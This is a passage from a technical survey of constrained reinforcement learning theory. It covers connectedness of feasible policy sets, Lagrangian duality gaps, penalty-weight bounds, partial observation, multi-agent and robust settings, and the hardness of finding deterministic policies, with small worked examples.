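The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and a tabular policy class, in which the agent can set the action probabilities in each state independently. The return is the long-run average reward per step. Every policy must also make the process ergodic, which means the agent can eventually get from any state to any other and does not cycle through the states with a fixed period. Each policy then has a unique stationary distribution μ(s), the long-run fraction of time the agent spends in state s, and this fraction is never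 zero.

Given two policies π₁ and π₂ with stationary distributions μ₁ and μ₂, the path between them is

π_α(a | s) = [α μ₁(s) π₁(a | s) + (1 − α) μ₂(s) π₂(a | s)] / [α μ₁(s) + (1 − α) μ₂(s)],

where α runs from 0 to 1. In each state the formula averages the two policies' action probabilities, weighting each policy by how often it visits that state.

The proof shows that π_α has the averaged occupancy measure. Suppose the agent's state has the distribution αμ₁ + (1 − α)μ₂ and the agent follows π_α for one step. The denominator in the formula for π_α cancels, so the new state distribution is α times the result of one step of π₁ from μ₁ plus 1 − α times the result of one step of π₂ from μ₂. Because μ₁ is stationary under π₁ and μ₂ is stationary under π₂, the step leaves the mixture unchanged. By ergodicity, π_α has only one stationary distribution, so it must be this mixture. The return of π_α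 is therefore α times the return of π₁ plus 1 − α times the return of π₂. If π₁ and π₂ both have returns of at least λ, so does every policy along the path.

The formula, applied to (1, 0.25) and (0.25, 1), gives only policies with pq = 0.25. The path therefore stays on the curved boundary of the feasible set, whereas the straight line passes through the infeasible corner.

Zeng and colleagues note that the result extends to discounted rewards. The two-decision example still violates the ergodicity assumption, because an agent that always stops never visits the second state, and the formula can then divide zero by zero. The path can avoid this if, before applying the formula, we gradually change each policy in the states it never visits until it matches the other policy there. These changes affect neither return nor cost. For example, the path from (0, 1) to (1, 0.25) can first lower q to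 0.25 while p is zero, and then raise p.

### Several constraints at once

The theorem is about return, but it also applies to cost, since keeping a cost below ξ is the same as keeping its negative above −ξ. With several constraints, one more property is needed to show that the intersection of their feasible sets is connected. Knowing that each set is connected is not enough, because two connected sets can overlap in two separate places, as two facing crescents do when they touch at both tips.

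The path between two policies depends on their visiting frequencies and action probabilities, but not on the reward. Zeng and colleagues call this stronger property equiconnectedness and use it to prove that a game between a learner and an adversary who tampers with the reward has an equilibrium. They do not discuss constraints, but their result implies that the feasible set is connected under any number of expected-cost constraints, because if two policies satisfy the constraints, so does every policy on the path between them.

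If π₁ is the best feasible policy and π₂ is any worse one, the return increases linearly along the path from π₂ to π₁. Under the ergodicity assumption, an arbitrarily small step along this path improves the return without breaking a constraint, so every local optimum of a tabular problem with expected-cost constraints is also global. If some states go unvisited, the path may begin with a stretch where the return does not improve, and a search that only follows improvement can stall there.

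Connectedness alone would not give this. Zeng and colleagues give the example of −(x² + y²)² + 4(x² + y²), a function shaped like a volcano. Its superlevel sets are all connected, since each is a ring or a disc, but the slope is zero at the bottom of the crater, so a method that follows the slope would stop there. They also construct a function with only two points of zero slope, both global maxima. A search cannot stop at a worse point on this function, even though its set of maxima is in two pieces.

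The argument covers every constraint that is linear in the occupancy measure. This includes a joint chance constraint if the state contains Schmid and colleagues' failure flag and the policy may depend on it. It also includes almost-sure constraints, because a violation has probability zero exactly when the expected number of violations is zero. In the two-decision example, the two edges that make up the almost-sure set meet at (0, 0).

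Constraints that are convex in the occupancy measure also keep the path feasible. In its discussion of imitation learning, *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* gives an example of a convex function, the KL divergence between the learner's occupancy measure and an expert's, which measures how much the two distributions differ. A limit on this divergence would leave the feasible set connected. A variance limit is neither linear nor convex in the occupancy measure, and in the previous section's example of such a limit, the feasible set had three separate pieces.

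### Neural-network policies

When a neural network computes the action probabilities from a description of the state, the feasible set consists of the weights that produce a feasible policy. Zeng and colleagues prove that superlevel sets are also connected in this case, under several conditions. Each state must have a different description. The activation function must be strictly increasing or strictly decreasing and take every real value, as the leaky ReLU does. The first layer must have at least 2|S| units, where |S| is the number of states, and each later layer must have fewer units than the one before it.

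The proof relies mainly on the first layer being wide enough that the weights can change, without changing the policy, until the layer's outputs for the different states are linearly independent. The later layers can then produce any table of positive action probabilities, and the weights can follow the same path formula as before. This path does not depend on the reward either, so the argument about several constraints also applies here.

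The width condition is hard to meet. A robot with 30 on-off sensors has 2³⁰ possible readings, about 1.07 billion, so if each reading is a state, the first layer needs more than 2.1 billion units. With continuous measurements such as joint angles, no finite width is enough. Zeng and colleagues call such networks impractical when there are many states, although they note that similar conditions are common in the theory of neural networks.

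There is also reason to doubt that a weaker condition would always be enough. Networks are useful because they apply what they learn in one state to similar states by tying those states' action probabilities together. A network as wide as the theorem requires can set each state's probabilities independently, as a table can. The theorem therefore does not apply to the networks that people train on large problems, and the next example shows that tied probabilities can disconnect the feasible set.

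### An agent that acts twice

Suppose an agent acts twice and chooses left or right each time. It can't tell the two occasions apart, so its policy is a single number p, the probability of choosing left. It incurs a cost of 1 if its two choices differ. The expected cost is p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p), and the threshold is 0.25.

The constraint 2p(1 − p) ≤ 0.25 rearranges to p² − p + 0.125 ≥ 0, which holds when p is at most about 0.146 or at least about 0.854. The feasible set is therefore two separate intervals, one containing "always right" and the other containing "always left". The cost peaks between them, reaching 0.5 at p = 0.5.

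The gap can leave a method that has to stay feasible during training with a much lower return. If every choice of right earns a reward of 1, the expected return is 2(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0. An agent that starts at p = 1 can lower p only to 0.854, where the return is about 0.29, compared with 2 for the best policy. To get further, it would need a single step large enough to jump across the gap.

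The feasible set would still be disconnected if the agent could tell the first occasion from the second. The agent would then have two probabilities, p₁ and p₂, and an expected cost of p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂. On any continuous path from "always right" to "always left", p₁ passes through 0.5, where the expected cost is 0.5 whatever p₂ is. The agent needs to remember its first choice. It can then repeat that choice, so p₁ can move from 0 to 1 while the cost stays at zero.

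This agrees with the theorem on connectedness. The cost of the second choice depends on the first, so the state has to include the first choice. The process therefore has three states: the start, the state after left and the state after right. A tabular policy has a separate probability for each state, and the set of feasible tabular policies is connected. The agent with a single p has to use the same probability in all three states.

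### Partial observation

The act-twice agent faces a simple case of a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, in which the agent receives an observation that may not identify the state. A memoryless policy chooses its action from the current observation alone. Müller and Montúfar note that one can also treat an agent with finite memory as memoryless by including the contents of its memory in the state.

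Müller and Montúfar's main result describes the occupancy measures that memoryless policies can produce. The balance conditions still hold, but an agent that receives the same observation in two states must act the same way in both, which adds polynomial equations and inequalities. The feasible set is then only part of the polytope and has curved pieces. The return is still linear in the occupancy measure, so the problem is to maximise a linear function under polynomial constraints. They used this form to solve a navigation problem in a grid world.

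The two-decision example shows where the curves come from. If the agent cannot tell its two states apart, then p = q. In occupancy coordinates, p is x + y and q is x / (x + y), so the condition becomes x = (x + y)². The agent can therefore reach only a curve inside the triangle. The policies p = 0 and p = 0.5 lie on the curve at (0, 0) and (0.25, 0.25), but their average, (0.125, 0.125), does not. No memoryless policy available to the agent has the averaged frequencies, so the path formula no longer applies. The feasible part of this curve, from p = 0 to p = 0.5, still happens to be connected.

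Müller and Montúfar also relate the curvature to how much the agent can see. If the policy changes for only one observation, the frequencies and the return are ratios of polynomials whose degree is at most the number of states that can produce that observation. With full observation this number is one, which gives the straight lines described earlier. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) proves that some optimal memoryless policy uses only limited randomness, so a search can leave out many of the more random policies.

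According to earlier work that Müller and Montúfar cite, memoryless policies can get stuck at local optima that are not global, whereas in fully observed problems every critical point is a global maximum under mild conditions. Their own theorems bound the number of critical points, but such a bound does not determine how many pieces a feasible set has. Zeng and colleagues leave open whether partial observation can disconnect the superlevel sets of a Markov decision process. The act-twice example shows that it can for short episodes and memoryless policies.

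Uncertainty about the environment has a similar effect. *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (2025) considers an agent that must use one policy in several possible environments. Each environment has its own convex set of occupancy measures, but requiring the same policy in all of them makes the combined set non-convex. This happens because the weights in the path formula are visiting frequencies, which differ between environments. If the agent always starts in the second state in a second version of the two-decision example, then averaging the occupancy measures of (1, 0.25) and (0.25, 1) requires q = 0.4 in the original environment and q = 0.625 in the new one, so no single policy produces the average in both.

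### A parallel in linear control

Control theory has had proofs of disconnected sets for longer. In a linear control problem, a vector x describes the state of a system, such as the positions and speeds of a machine's parts, and the controller applies a force that is a fixed linear function of its measurements. The matrix K of coefficients, called the gain, corresponds to the policy. A gain is stabilising if the system returns to rest from any starting state. With other gains the total cost over time may be infinite, so the search for the best gain is restricted to stabilising gains.

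Fatkhullin and Polyak (2020), in *Optimizing Static Linear Feedback*, compare controllers that measure the whole state with controllers that measure only part of it. If the controller measures the whole state, the set of stabilising gains can be non-convex, but it is connected. The proof uses a change of variables that maps a convex set of matrices continuously onto the stabilising gains. Convex sets are connected, and continuous maps preserve connectedness. The matrices serve the same purpose as occupancy measures. The result also holds under an expected-cost constraint that limits the gains to those whose expected quadratic cost is no higher than that of a given starting gain.

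With partial measurements, this change of variables no longer works and the set can fall into pieces. One of Fatkhullin and Polyak's examples has three state variables, one measurement and therefore a single number k as the gain. The gain is stabilising if

k + α > 0 and (k + α)(2k + 1) > 5k + 1 > 0,

where α is a property of the system. For α = 1, the second condition reduces to k(k − 1) > 0 together with k > −0.2. The stabilising gains are those between −0.2 and 0 and those above 1, with a gap between them. (The paper prints α = −1 for this case, but its formula gives two pieces at α = 1.) For α = 1.4 the gap closes and every k above −0.2 is stabilising, but the cost still has two local minima. Joining the pieces does not by itself make the search easy.

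The number of pieces depends on how the controller is built. With one measurement and one control input, there are at most n + 1 pieces for a system with n state variables. In decentralised control, where each part of the controller may use only certain measurements, the number can grow exponentially. Fatkhullin and Polyak prove that gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the gain in the direction that lowers the cost fastest, reaches the best gain when the controller measures the whole state. Otherwise, they prove only that it reaches a point where the cost has zero slope.

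### How far the claim of non-convexity goes

Ma, Xia and Zhang (2025), in *Characterizing nonconvex boundaries via scalarization*, write that the space of feasible policies in constrained reinforcement learning can be "exceedingly nonconvex". They make this remark while listing possible applications, but give no proof or measurement there. Their theorems are about sets in general, and show how to find every boundary point of a set by sliding a small cone towards it from many directions. This works even for disconnected sets, provided they have no infinitely sharp inward-pointing cusps. Ma, Xia and Zhang suggest that knowing the boundary of the feasible set could greatly reduce the region training has to search.

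For tabular policies and expected costs, the feasible set is convex in occupancy coordinates but has a curved boundary in policy coordinates. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) uses the term hidden convexity for problems that become convex after a non-linear but invertible change of variables, and Markov decision processes are its main example. In occupancy coordinates, the boundary consists of flat faces with known equations, so it doesn't have to be traced point by point. The curvature in policy coordinates doesn't split the set into separate pieces or create false optima.

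Hidden convexity also helps algorithms that work in the original variables. *Global Solutions to Non-Convex Functional Constrained Problems with Hidden Convexity* (2025) presents such algorithms for constrained problems. They converge to a global minimum without constraint qualifications, the regularity conditions that analyses of non-convex constraints typically require. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) treats constrained exploration as another problem with hidden convexity, since an exploring agent tries to maximise the entropy of its occupancy measure, which is a concave function of that measure. The convex structure is also why expected-cost problems have no duality gap under Slater's condition.

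The change of coordinates has practical limits. Bai and colleagues point out that solving the linear program requires the transition probabilities, which a learning agent usually does not know. The program also has one variable for each state-action pair, and Milosevic and colleagues consider linear programming unsuitable for high-dimensional or continuous control. Most agents on such tasks use networks far narrower than Zeng and colleagues' theorem requires, and many have only partial observations. Ma and colleagues' description is more plausible there, because the proofs of connectedness no longer apply and small counterexamples exist. But the counterexamples show only that a feasible set can be disconnected, not how often this happens with the networks and tasks used in practice.

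## Proofs about penalty weights and duality

An agent can treat a constrained problem as an ordinary one by subtracting a penalty for cost from its reward. If some policy keeps expected cost strictly below its limit, the convexity of the occupancy polytope guarantees that some penalty weight gives the exact optimal value of the constrained problem. But that weight often does not identify a policy that satisfies the constraint.

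### The Lagrangian and the dual problem

For one constraint, the Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = V_r(π) − λ · (V_c(π) − ξ).

The Lagrange multiplier λ is at least zero and is the penalty per unit of cost. With several constraints, each has its own multiplier and the penalties add up. If reward and cost have the same discount factor, V_r(π) − λV_c(π) is the expected discounted total of r − λc. The Lagrangian's remaining term, λξ, does not depend on the policy. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can therefore maximise the Lagrangian for a fixed λ by training on the combined reward r − λc.

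The dual function D(λ) is the largest value of L(π, λ) over all policies. For every λ, it is an upper bound on the constrained optimum, because the best feasible policy has cost at most ξ and so the penalty term cannot reduce its score. The dual problem is to find the λ that gives the lowest bound, and the duality gap is the difference between that bound and the optimum.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) points out two advantages of the dual problem. It has only one variable per constraint, and the dual function D is always convex because it is the maximum of functions linear in λ. Evaluating D is hard because it requires solving a full reinforcement learning problem for each λ.

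In the two-decision example, the return is p + 2pq and the cost is pq, so the Lagrangian is p + (2 − λ)pq + 0.25λ. The risky action brings 2 more reward than the safe one but incurs a penalty of λ. The agent should therefore always take the risky action if λ is below 2 and never take it if λ is above 2.

| λ | Best response | Return | Cost | D(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | p = 1, q = 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
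| 1 | p = 1, q = 1 | 3 | 1 | 2.25 |
| 2 | p = 1, any q | 1 + 2q | q | 1.5 |
| 3 | p = 1, q = 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.75 |
| 4 | p = 1, q = 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The dual function is 3 − 0.75λ for λ ≤ 2 and 1 + 0.25λ for λ > 2. Its minimum is 1.5, which is also the best return of any feasible policy, so the duality gap is zero.

### The curve of best return

Let R(x) be the highest return of any policy whose expected cost is at most x, with R(x) = −∞ if no such policy exists. In the example, R(x) = 1 + 2x for x between 0 and 1, and R(x) = 3 for larger x.

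On a graph of R, D(λ) is the height at x = ξ of the lowest straight line of slope λ that stays on or above the curve. If R is concave and ξ is not at an endpoint of the curve, one of these lines touches the curve at ξ, so the duality gap is zero. If the curve at ξ lies below a straight line between two of its points, no line from above can touch it there, and the gap is the vertical distance at ξ between the curve and the line that comes closest.

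Paternain and colleagues prove that R is concave. They assume bounded rewards and costs, a policy strictly below the threshold (Slater's condition), and a policy class that contains every stochastic policy. States and actions may be continuous as long as their sets are closed and bounded. The proof has four steps:

1. By a known result in convex analysis, which they call Fenchel–Moreau, there is no duality gap if Slater's condition holds and R is concave.
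2. Take two thresholds x₁ and x₂, and let π₁ and π₂ be the best policies for them. (If no policy meets one of the thresholds, R is −∞ there and the inequality needed for concavity holds trivially.)
3. The set of occupancy measures is convex, so for any μ between 0 and 1 some policy has the occupancy measure μd₁ + (1 − μ)d₂. Return and cost are linear in the occupancy measure. This policy therefore has return μR(x₁) + (1 − μ)R(x₂) and cost at most μx₁ + (1 − μ)x₂.
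4. The best return at the threshold μx₁ + (1 − μ)x₂ is at least the return of this policy, which is the definition of concavity.

The proof also works for several constraints, with x as a list of thresholds.

There is no duality gap as long as R is concave, and R can be concave even when the set of occupancy measures is not convex. For the agent that can't tell its two states apart (p = q), the occupancy measures form a curve, but R(x) = √x + 2x is concave, so there is no gap. At λ = 3 the Lagrangian is p − p² + 0.75, and its maximum is 1, the same as this agent's constrained optimum.

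### The right weight can leave the policy open

At λ = 2 in the original example, every policy with p = 1 maximises the Lagrangian. These policies include both the best feasible policy, with q = 0.25, and the reckless policy, with q = 1, so even the perfect weight gives a learning algorithm no basis for choosing between them. A slightly different weight doesn't help either. Just below 2, the agent always takes the risk, which breaks the constraint, and just above 2 it never does, which leaves the budget unused.

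Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) prove in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that every optimal policy of the constrained problem maximises the Lagrangian at the optimal multiplier, but that a policy that maximises this Lagrangian need not be optimal or even feasible.

Their example is a monitoring task with three places, a base and two sites. From the base, the agent moves to one of the sites. From a site, it either stays or returns to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time at each site and as much of the rest as possible at the base. Choosing between the two available moves with equal probability in every place solves the task. In the unconstrained version, the agent earns 1 for each step at the base and a weight, λ₁ or λ₂, for each step at the corresponding site. If both weights are below 1, the agent spends half its time at the base, which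 leaves only half for the sites when they need two thirds. If one weight is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent stays at that site forever. If both weights are 1, the agent earns the same reward everywhere, so every policy is optimal, including those that violate the constraints.

Such ties are common. Maximising the Lagrangian at a fixed λ is an unconstrained problem, and an unconstrained Markov decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy. So if only a randomised policy solves the constrained problem, it must share the maximum with a deterministic one. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, use the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that a fixed combined reward can replace the constraint.

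The multiplier is the slope of R at the threshold, so it measures how much R rises when the budget increases slightly. In the two-decision example, the slope is 2 for every threshold between 0 and 1, while the best q equals the threshold, so λ gives no information about q. Similarly, in one of Ding and colleagues' examples, the optimal multiplier stays at 1 as the probability of starting in one of the two states rises from a half to one, even though the optimal probability of an action in that state rises from 0 to 1.

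Recovery works when the Lagrangian has a single maximiser. The agent with p = q is an example, since p − p² + 0.75 is largest only at p = 0.5.

### Mixing policies and regularising

One way to handle the ties is to mix policies. A typical dual method alternates between training on r − λc and adjusting λ, raising it when the policy's cost exceeds the budget and lowering it when the cost is below the budget. In the example, the method switches between always taking the risk and never taking it. A mixture of one quarter the first policy and three quarters the second has an average cost of 0.25 and an average return of 1.5. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, note that the mixture converges to an optimal solution, although the last policy may not.

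The mixture has to be over whole policies or occupancy measures, since averaging action probabilities can violate the constraint. Averaging neural network weights is not a substitute either. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues note that one may have to store the parameters of every policy in the mixture, which they consider impractical.

Regularisation removes the ties by changing the objective. Ding and colleagues add τ · (H(π) + λ²/2) to the Lagrangian, where H is the policy's entropy and τ is a small positive number. The entropy term favours more random policies, and the λ² term gives the minimisation over λ a single solution. Ding and colleagues prove that the regularised problem has exactly one saddle point, a pair (π, λ) in which each is the best response to the other. Müller and colleagues extend the approach to problems with several constraints.

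In the example, regularisation replaces the jump at λ = 2 with a smooth curve:

q = 1 / (1 + exp((λ − 2)/τ)).

With τ = 0.01, the saddle point is at about λ = 2.01 and q = 0.27. This policy is close to the right one but slightly unsafe, because the λ² term raises its cost, also 0.27, above the threshold by τλ. One can make τ smaller or tighten the threshold in advance. Ding and colleagues tighten the threshold to ensure that the final policy violates no constraint.

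### Putting the multiplier into the state

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues keep λ changing after training has finished. During training, the agent learns a policy π(a | s, λ) that maximises the Lagrangian for every value of λ it may meet. During use, it updates λ after each block of steps. In terms of cost, the rule is

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (average cost in the block − ξ)),

where η is a step size and ξ is here a limit on the average cost per step.

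The two-decision example shows how this works if we treat each episode as a block and its total cost as the block's cost. While λ is below 2, the agent takes the risk and incurs a cost of 1, so λ rises by 0.75η. While λ is above 2, the agent plays safe and λ falls by 0.25η. To stay near 2, λ must fall three times for every rise. This switching makes the agent take the risk in one episode out of four, a mix that no single setting of λ produces, and its average return is 1.5.

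The multiplier λ tracks the agent's accumulated past violations, except that it can't go below zero. This floor limits how much the agent can offset later violations by being safer than necessary. As an extra state variable, λ resembles the remaining budget z in Sauté RL, but z enforces a limit within each episode, whereas λ enforces a long-run average and allows single blocks to exceed the limit.

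Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that, with probability one, the long-run averages along the agent's trajectory satisfy every constraint. The expected long-run reward is within ηB²/2 of the optimum, where B bounds the difference between a single step's constraint reward and its target. The theorem assumes that a strictly feasible policy exists and that each block gives an unbiased estimate of the policy's long-run constraint values. It also assumes that training has found a maximiser for each λ, but training a neural network may not find one.

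In a test of the method, a simulated agent had to spend at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of its time in four regions of a square. All 100 runs of 200,000 steps met the four requirements.

*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) also adds cumulative constraint information z to the state, but it has no explicit multiplier. It adds Φ(z) − Φ(z′) to the reward at each step, where z′ is the next value of z and Φ is a Huber function, quadratic near zero and linear further out. For small changes in z, the slope of Φ acts as λ, so the penalty weight grows as violations accumulate, up to a fixed maximum. The change in reward stays bounded, so the method avoids the infinite penalty that Sauté RL needs for almost-sure safety. Its proofs concern regret and constraint violation rather than almost-sure safety.

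### How the margin limits the weight

The methods above are easier to run if one knows how large λ might have to be. The margin provides a limit. Let π̄ be a policy whose cost is ζ below the threshold, and let λ* be an optimal multiplier. With no duality gap, the constrained optimum V* equals D(λ*). Since D(λ*) is the maximum over all policies, it is at least the value for π̄:

V* = D(λ*) ≥ V_r(π̄) + λ*ζ.

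Rearranging gives the bound that Ding and colleagues state:

λ* ≤ (V* − V_r(π̄)) / ζ.

In the example, the policy that always enters and plays safe has return 1 and cost 0, so it gives a bound of (1.5 − 1)/0.25 = 2, which equals the optimal multiplier. The policy that always stops also has cost 0, but its return is 0, so it gives a bound of 6.

Any policy strictly below the threshold can be used, with its distance from the threshold replacing ζ. Because V* is unknown before training, algorithms generally use the largest possible return instead. For rewards between 0 and 1, Ding and colleagues search for λ between 0 and 1/((1 − γ)ζ). For H-step episodes with several constraints, Müller and colleagues use H divided by the smallest margin.

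These bounds can be far higher than necessary, because a small margin allows a large multiplier but doesn't require one. If the threshold in the example falls to 0.01, the always-stop policy gives a bound of 1.02/0.01 = 102, although the right weight is still 2.

The kinked penalty max(f, 0) from the first section also works when its weight is above λ*. The example used a weight of 3, but any λ above 2 recovers the right policy. However, max(V_c(π) − ξ, 0) depends on an average over all episodes and is not the expected total of any fixed reward, so an agent can't simply train on it as it can on r − λc.

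### When there is no margin

For almost-sure constraints, Wachi and colleagues set f to one minus a probability, so f is never negative and no policy can satisfy the constraint with a margin. The bound on λ would then require dividing by zero.

In the two-decision example, an almost-sure limit of 0.25 gives f = pq, the probability that an episode costs 1. This is the same as an expected-cost constraint with threshold 0. The Lagrangian is p + (2 − λ)pq, and the dual function is 3 − λ for λ ≤ 2 and 1 for λ > 2. Its minimum equals the constrained optimum of 1, so there is no duality gap. Every λ ≥ 2 is optimal, so the set of optimal multipliers is no longer bounded, although the smallest is still 2. For any λ > 2, the only maximiser is the correct policy, p = 1, q = 0, so the policy is easier to recover here than it was with a margin.

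This result depends on the shape of R at the threshold. With finitely many states and actions, the linear program makes R piecewise linear, so its slope is finite and an optimal multiplier exists whenever some policy is feasible. For other policy classes, an optimal multiplier may not exist. For the agent with p = q, the almost-sure constraint is p² = 0, and R(x) = √x + 2x is infinitely steep at zero. At λ = 12 the agent's best response is p = 0.05. Raising λ further brings p closer to zero, but no finite λ makes it zero. The duality gap is still zero because D(λ) approaches the optimum of 0 as λ grows, but no multiplier attains that optimum.

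For almost-sure limits on single steps, Wachi and colleagues use an f that multiplies probabilities across steps, so it is generally not an expected total of costs. The expected number of violations is such a total, and it is zero for exactly the same policies as f. Replacing f with it allows training on a combined reward, but it is also never negative, so the margin is still zero.

### Policy classes that only approximate

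The theorem of Paternain and colleagues assumes that the agent can choose any stochastic policy. To cover neural networks, they define an ε-universal class. For every stochastic policy, such a class contains a policy whose action probabilities in each state differ from the original's by at most ε in total. These differences build up as they lead the agent into different states, so the occupancy measures of the two policies may differ by up to ε/(1 − γ) in total.

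Let V* be the constrained optimum over all policies and D_θ the lowest dual value when the agent may use only policies from the class. The theorem states that

V* ≥ D_θ ≥ V* − (B₀ + λ_ε B) · ε/(1 − γ),

where B₀ and B bound the size of the reward and the cost per step, and λ_ε is the optimal multiplier for a slightly tighter threshold.

As printed, the lower bound appears to lack a second factor of 1 − γ in the denominator. The bound on occupancy measures is for frequencies that sum to one, whereas V* is an unscaled total. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step until it slips, γ is 0.9, and the constraint has no effect. An agent that never slips has a return of 10. If every policy in the class slips with probability at least 0.01 per step, then ε = 0.02 and the best return is about 9.17. The loss is 0.83, but the printed bound allows at most 0.2. Dividing by (1 − γ)² instead gives a bound of 2.

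With this correction, the bound follows from a short argument. Let δ = Bε/(1 − γ)² be the largest error in cost, and take the best policy for the threshold ξ − δ. Since R is concave, the tighter threshold lowers the best return by at most λ_ε δ. Some policy in the class is close to this one. Its cost is at most δ higher, so it meets the original threshold, and its return is at most B₀ε/(1 − γ)² lower. The best feasible policy in the class therefore has a return near V*. D_θ lies between that return and V*, so the duality gap within the class is also small.

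The argument works only if there is room to tighten the threshold. If δ exceeds the margin ζ, there may be no policy that meets the tighter threshold, and the bound is vacuous. Long horizons make this more likely because the factor 1/(1 − γ)² is 10,000 at γ = 0.99, so ε has to be very small.

Paternain and colleagues illustrated the effect in a grid world where the agent must avoid an unsafe bridge with 99 per cent probability. They made the policy class coarser by forcing groups of neighbouring squares to share action probabilities. The gap grew with the size of the groups, and with very large groups the agent failed to learn a successful policy.

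They also acknowledge that most networks in use do not meet their definition. For continuous actions, a network typically outputs the mean of a distribution and sometimes its variance. Such a policy can't swerve left half the time and right half the time without also driving straight ahead in some episodes. A larger network computes the mean more accurately but doesn't remove this limitation, so ε does not shrink towards zero. The claim that parametrisation loses "almost nothing" therefore doesn't apply to these policies.

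### Deterministic policies

Restricting the two-decision example to deterministic policies creates a duality gap of 0.5. The best feasible return drops to 1, but the dual function stays the same because, for every λ, some deterministic policy already maximises the Lagrangian. The lowest dual value is therefore still 1.5.

Rozada, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs*, prove that the duality gap is zero for deterministic policies in continuous spaces if two conditions hold. Some deterministic policy must satisfy the constraint strictly, and the process must be non-atomic, meaning that no single state has positive probability, either as a starting state or as the next state after any action.

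The agent can then use natural variation in the state instead of a coin toss. Suppose that on entering the second state it also observes a number u, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. It can take the risk when u is below 0.25 and play safe otherwise. This rule is deterministic but has the same cost and return as randomizing with q = 0.25.

Rozada and colleagues work with the set of all achievable pairs of return and cost. They cannot reuse the earlier proof because the occupancy measures of deterministic policies do not form a convex set. In a non-atomic process, however, deterministic policies achieve the same return-cost pairs as all policies together, and the set of these pairs is convex, which makes R concave.

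They consider the condition mild because physical systems usually contain random disturbances. A simulator violates it if it always starts from the same state or has no noise. The theorem doesn't limit how complicated the deterministic policy may be. If the only randomness is slight sensor noise, the policy may have to change its action in response to tiny differences in the reading, which a smooth neural network would represent poorly.

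### Several agents and uncertain dynamics

Chen, Huang and Zhou (2024), in *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a duality gap can exist when several agents work towards a common goal but choose their actions independently. This independence places a quadratic, non-convex condition on the occupancy measure.

A one-step problem with two agents shows the effect. Each agent chooses "risky" or "safe". If both choose risky, the reward is 3 and the cost is 1. If both choose safe, the reward is 1 and the cost is 0. If they differ, both the reward and the cost are 0. The threshold on expected cost is 0.25. With a shared random signal, the agents can both choose risky a quarter of the time and both choose safe otherwise, for a return of 1.5. Without one, they choose risky with independent probabilities x and y. The return is then 3xy + (1 −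 x)(1 − y), the cost is xy, and the best feasible return is only 1. The dual value is 1.5 in both cases, because at any λ some pair of fixed choices maximises the Lagrangian, and fixed choices need no shared signal. The duality gap for independent agents is therefore 0.5.

*A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (2024) reports that the gap persists when each agent's policy has a limited number of parameters. But a smaller policy class can also close a gap. If both agents can only play safe, the optimum and the lowest dual value are both 1. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* (2023) proves that there is no gap for cooperating agents with partial observations. Its proof uses a minimax theorem that requires the set of joint policies to be convex and compact. In the example above, a shared coin toss makes the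 set of joint action distributions convex.

Uncertainty about the environment can also create a duality gap. In robust constrained reinforcement learning, the transition probabilities are known only to lie in some range, and both the return and the constraint take their worst-case values over that range. In *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) use a two-state process to prove that the gap can be positive. The agent earns 1 per step in the first state and nothing in the second. In the first state it can stay or try to leave, and an attempt succeeds with an uncertain probability. From the second state it always returns to the first.

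A duality gap can arise when reward and the constraint have different worst cases. Suppose that the agent must spend at least 10 per cent of its time in the second state and that an attempt to leave the first state succeeds with a probability between 0.25 and 1. Reward is lowest when this probability is 1, because the agent then leaves the first state most often, but the constraint is hardest to meet when it is 0.25. One policy therefore has two occupancy measures, one for each worst case, and the step of the proof that averages occupancy measures fails. An agent that tries to leave with probability 4/9 just meets the requirement, and its worst-case average reward is about 0.69, below the lowest dual value of 0.75.

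A fair coin toss also closes this gap. An agent that tosses once, and then either never tries to leave or always tries, has a worst-case reward of 0.75 and just meets the requirement. In general, the worst case of an average is never worse than the average of the worst cases, so allowing such mixtures makes R concave. Ma and colleagues mention that Zhang and colleagues had earlier proved strong duality for robust problems by choosing a different policy space. Ma and colleagues also caution that a positive gap doesn't by itself prevent a method that updates policy and multiplier together from converging to the best policy.

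## Proofs that finding a feasible policy can be intractable

A different method may avoid the duality gap that penalty methods can face, but NP-hardness is a problem for every method. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every problem whose answers a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has a fast algorithm. "Fast" here means in polynomial time, so that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. An approximation scheme is an algorithm that gets within any chosen accuracy of the optimum and runs in polynomial time once that accuracy is fixed.

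The hardness proofs below hold even if the agent knows all the rewards, costs and transition probabilities. The difficulty is computational, so more data would not remove it.

### Deterministic policies

Under expected-cost constraints, the linear program finds the best stochastic policy in polynomial time, but a developer may not want a policy that randomises. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random.

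Finding the best deterministic policy means choosing among the corners of the uncut occupancy polytope. The two-decision example has only four deterministic policies, so we can easily check them all and find that the best feasible one returns 1 instead of 1.5. With two actions in each of 100 states, however, there are 2¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, or about 10³⁰.

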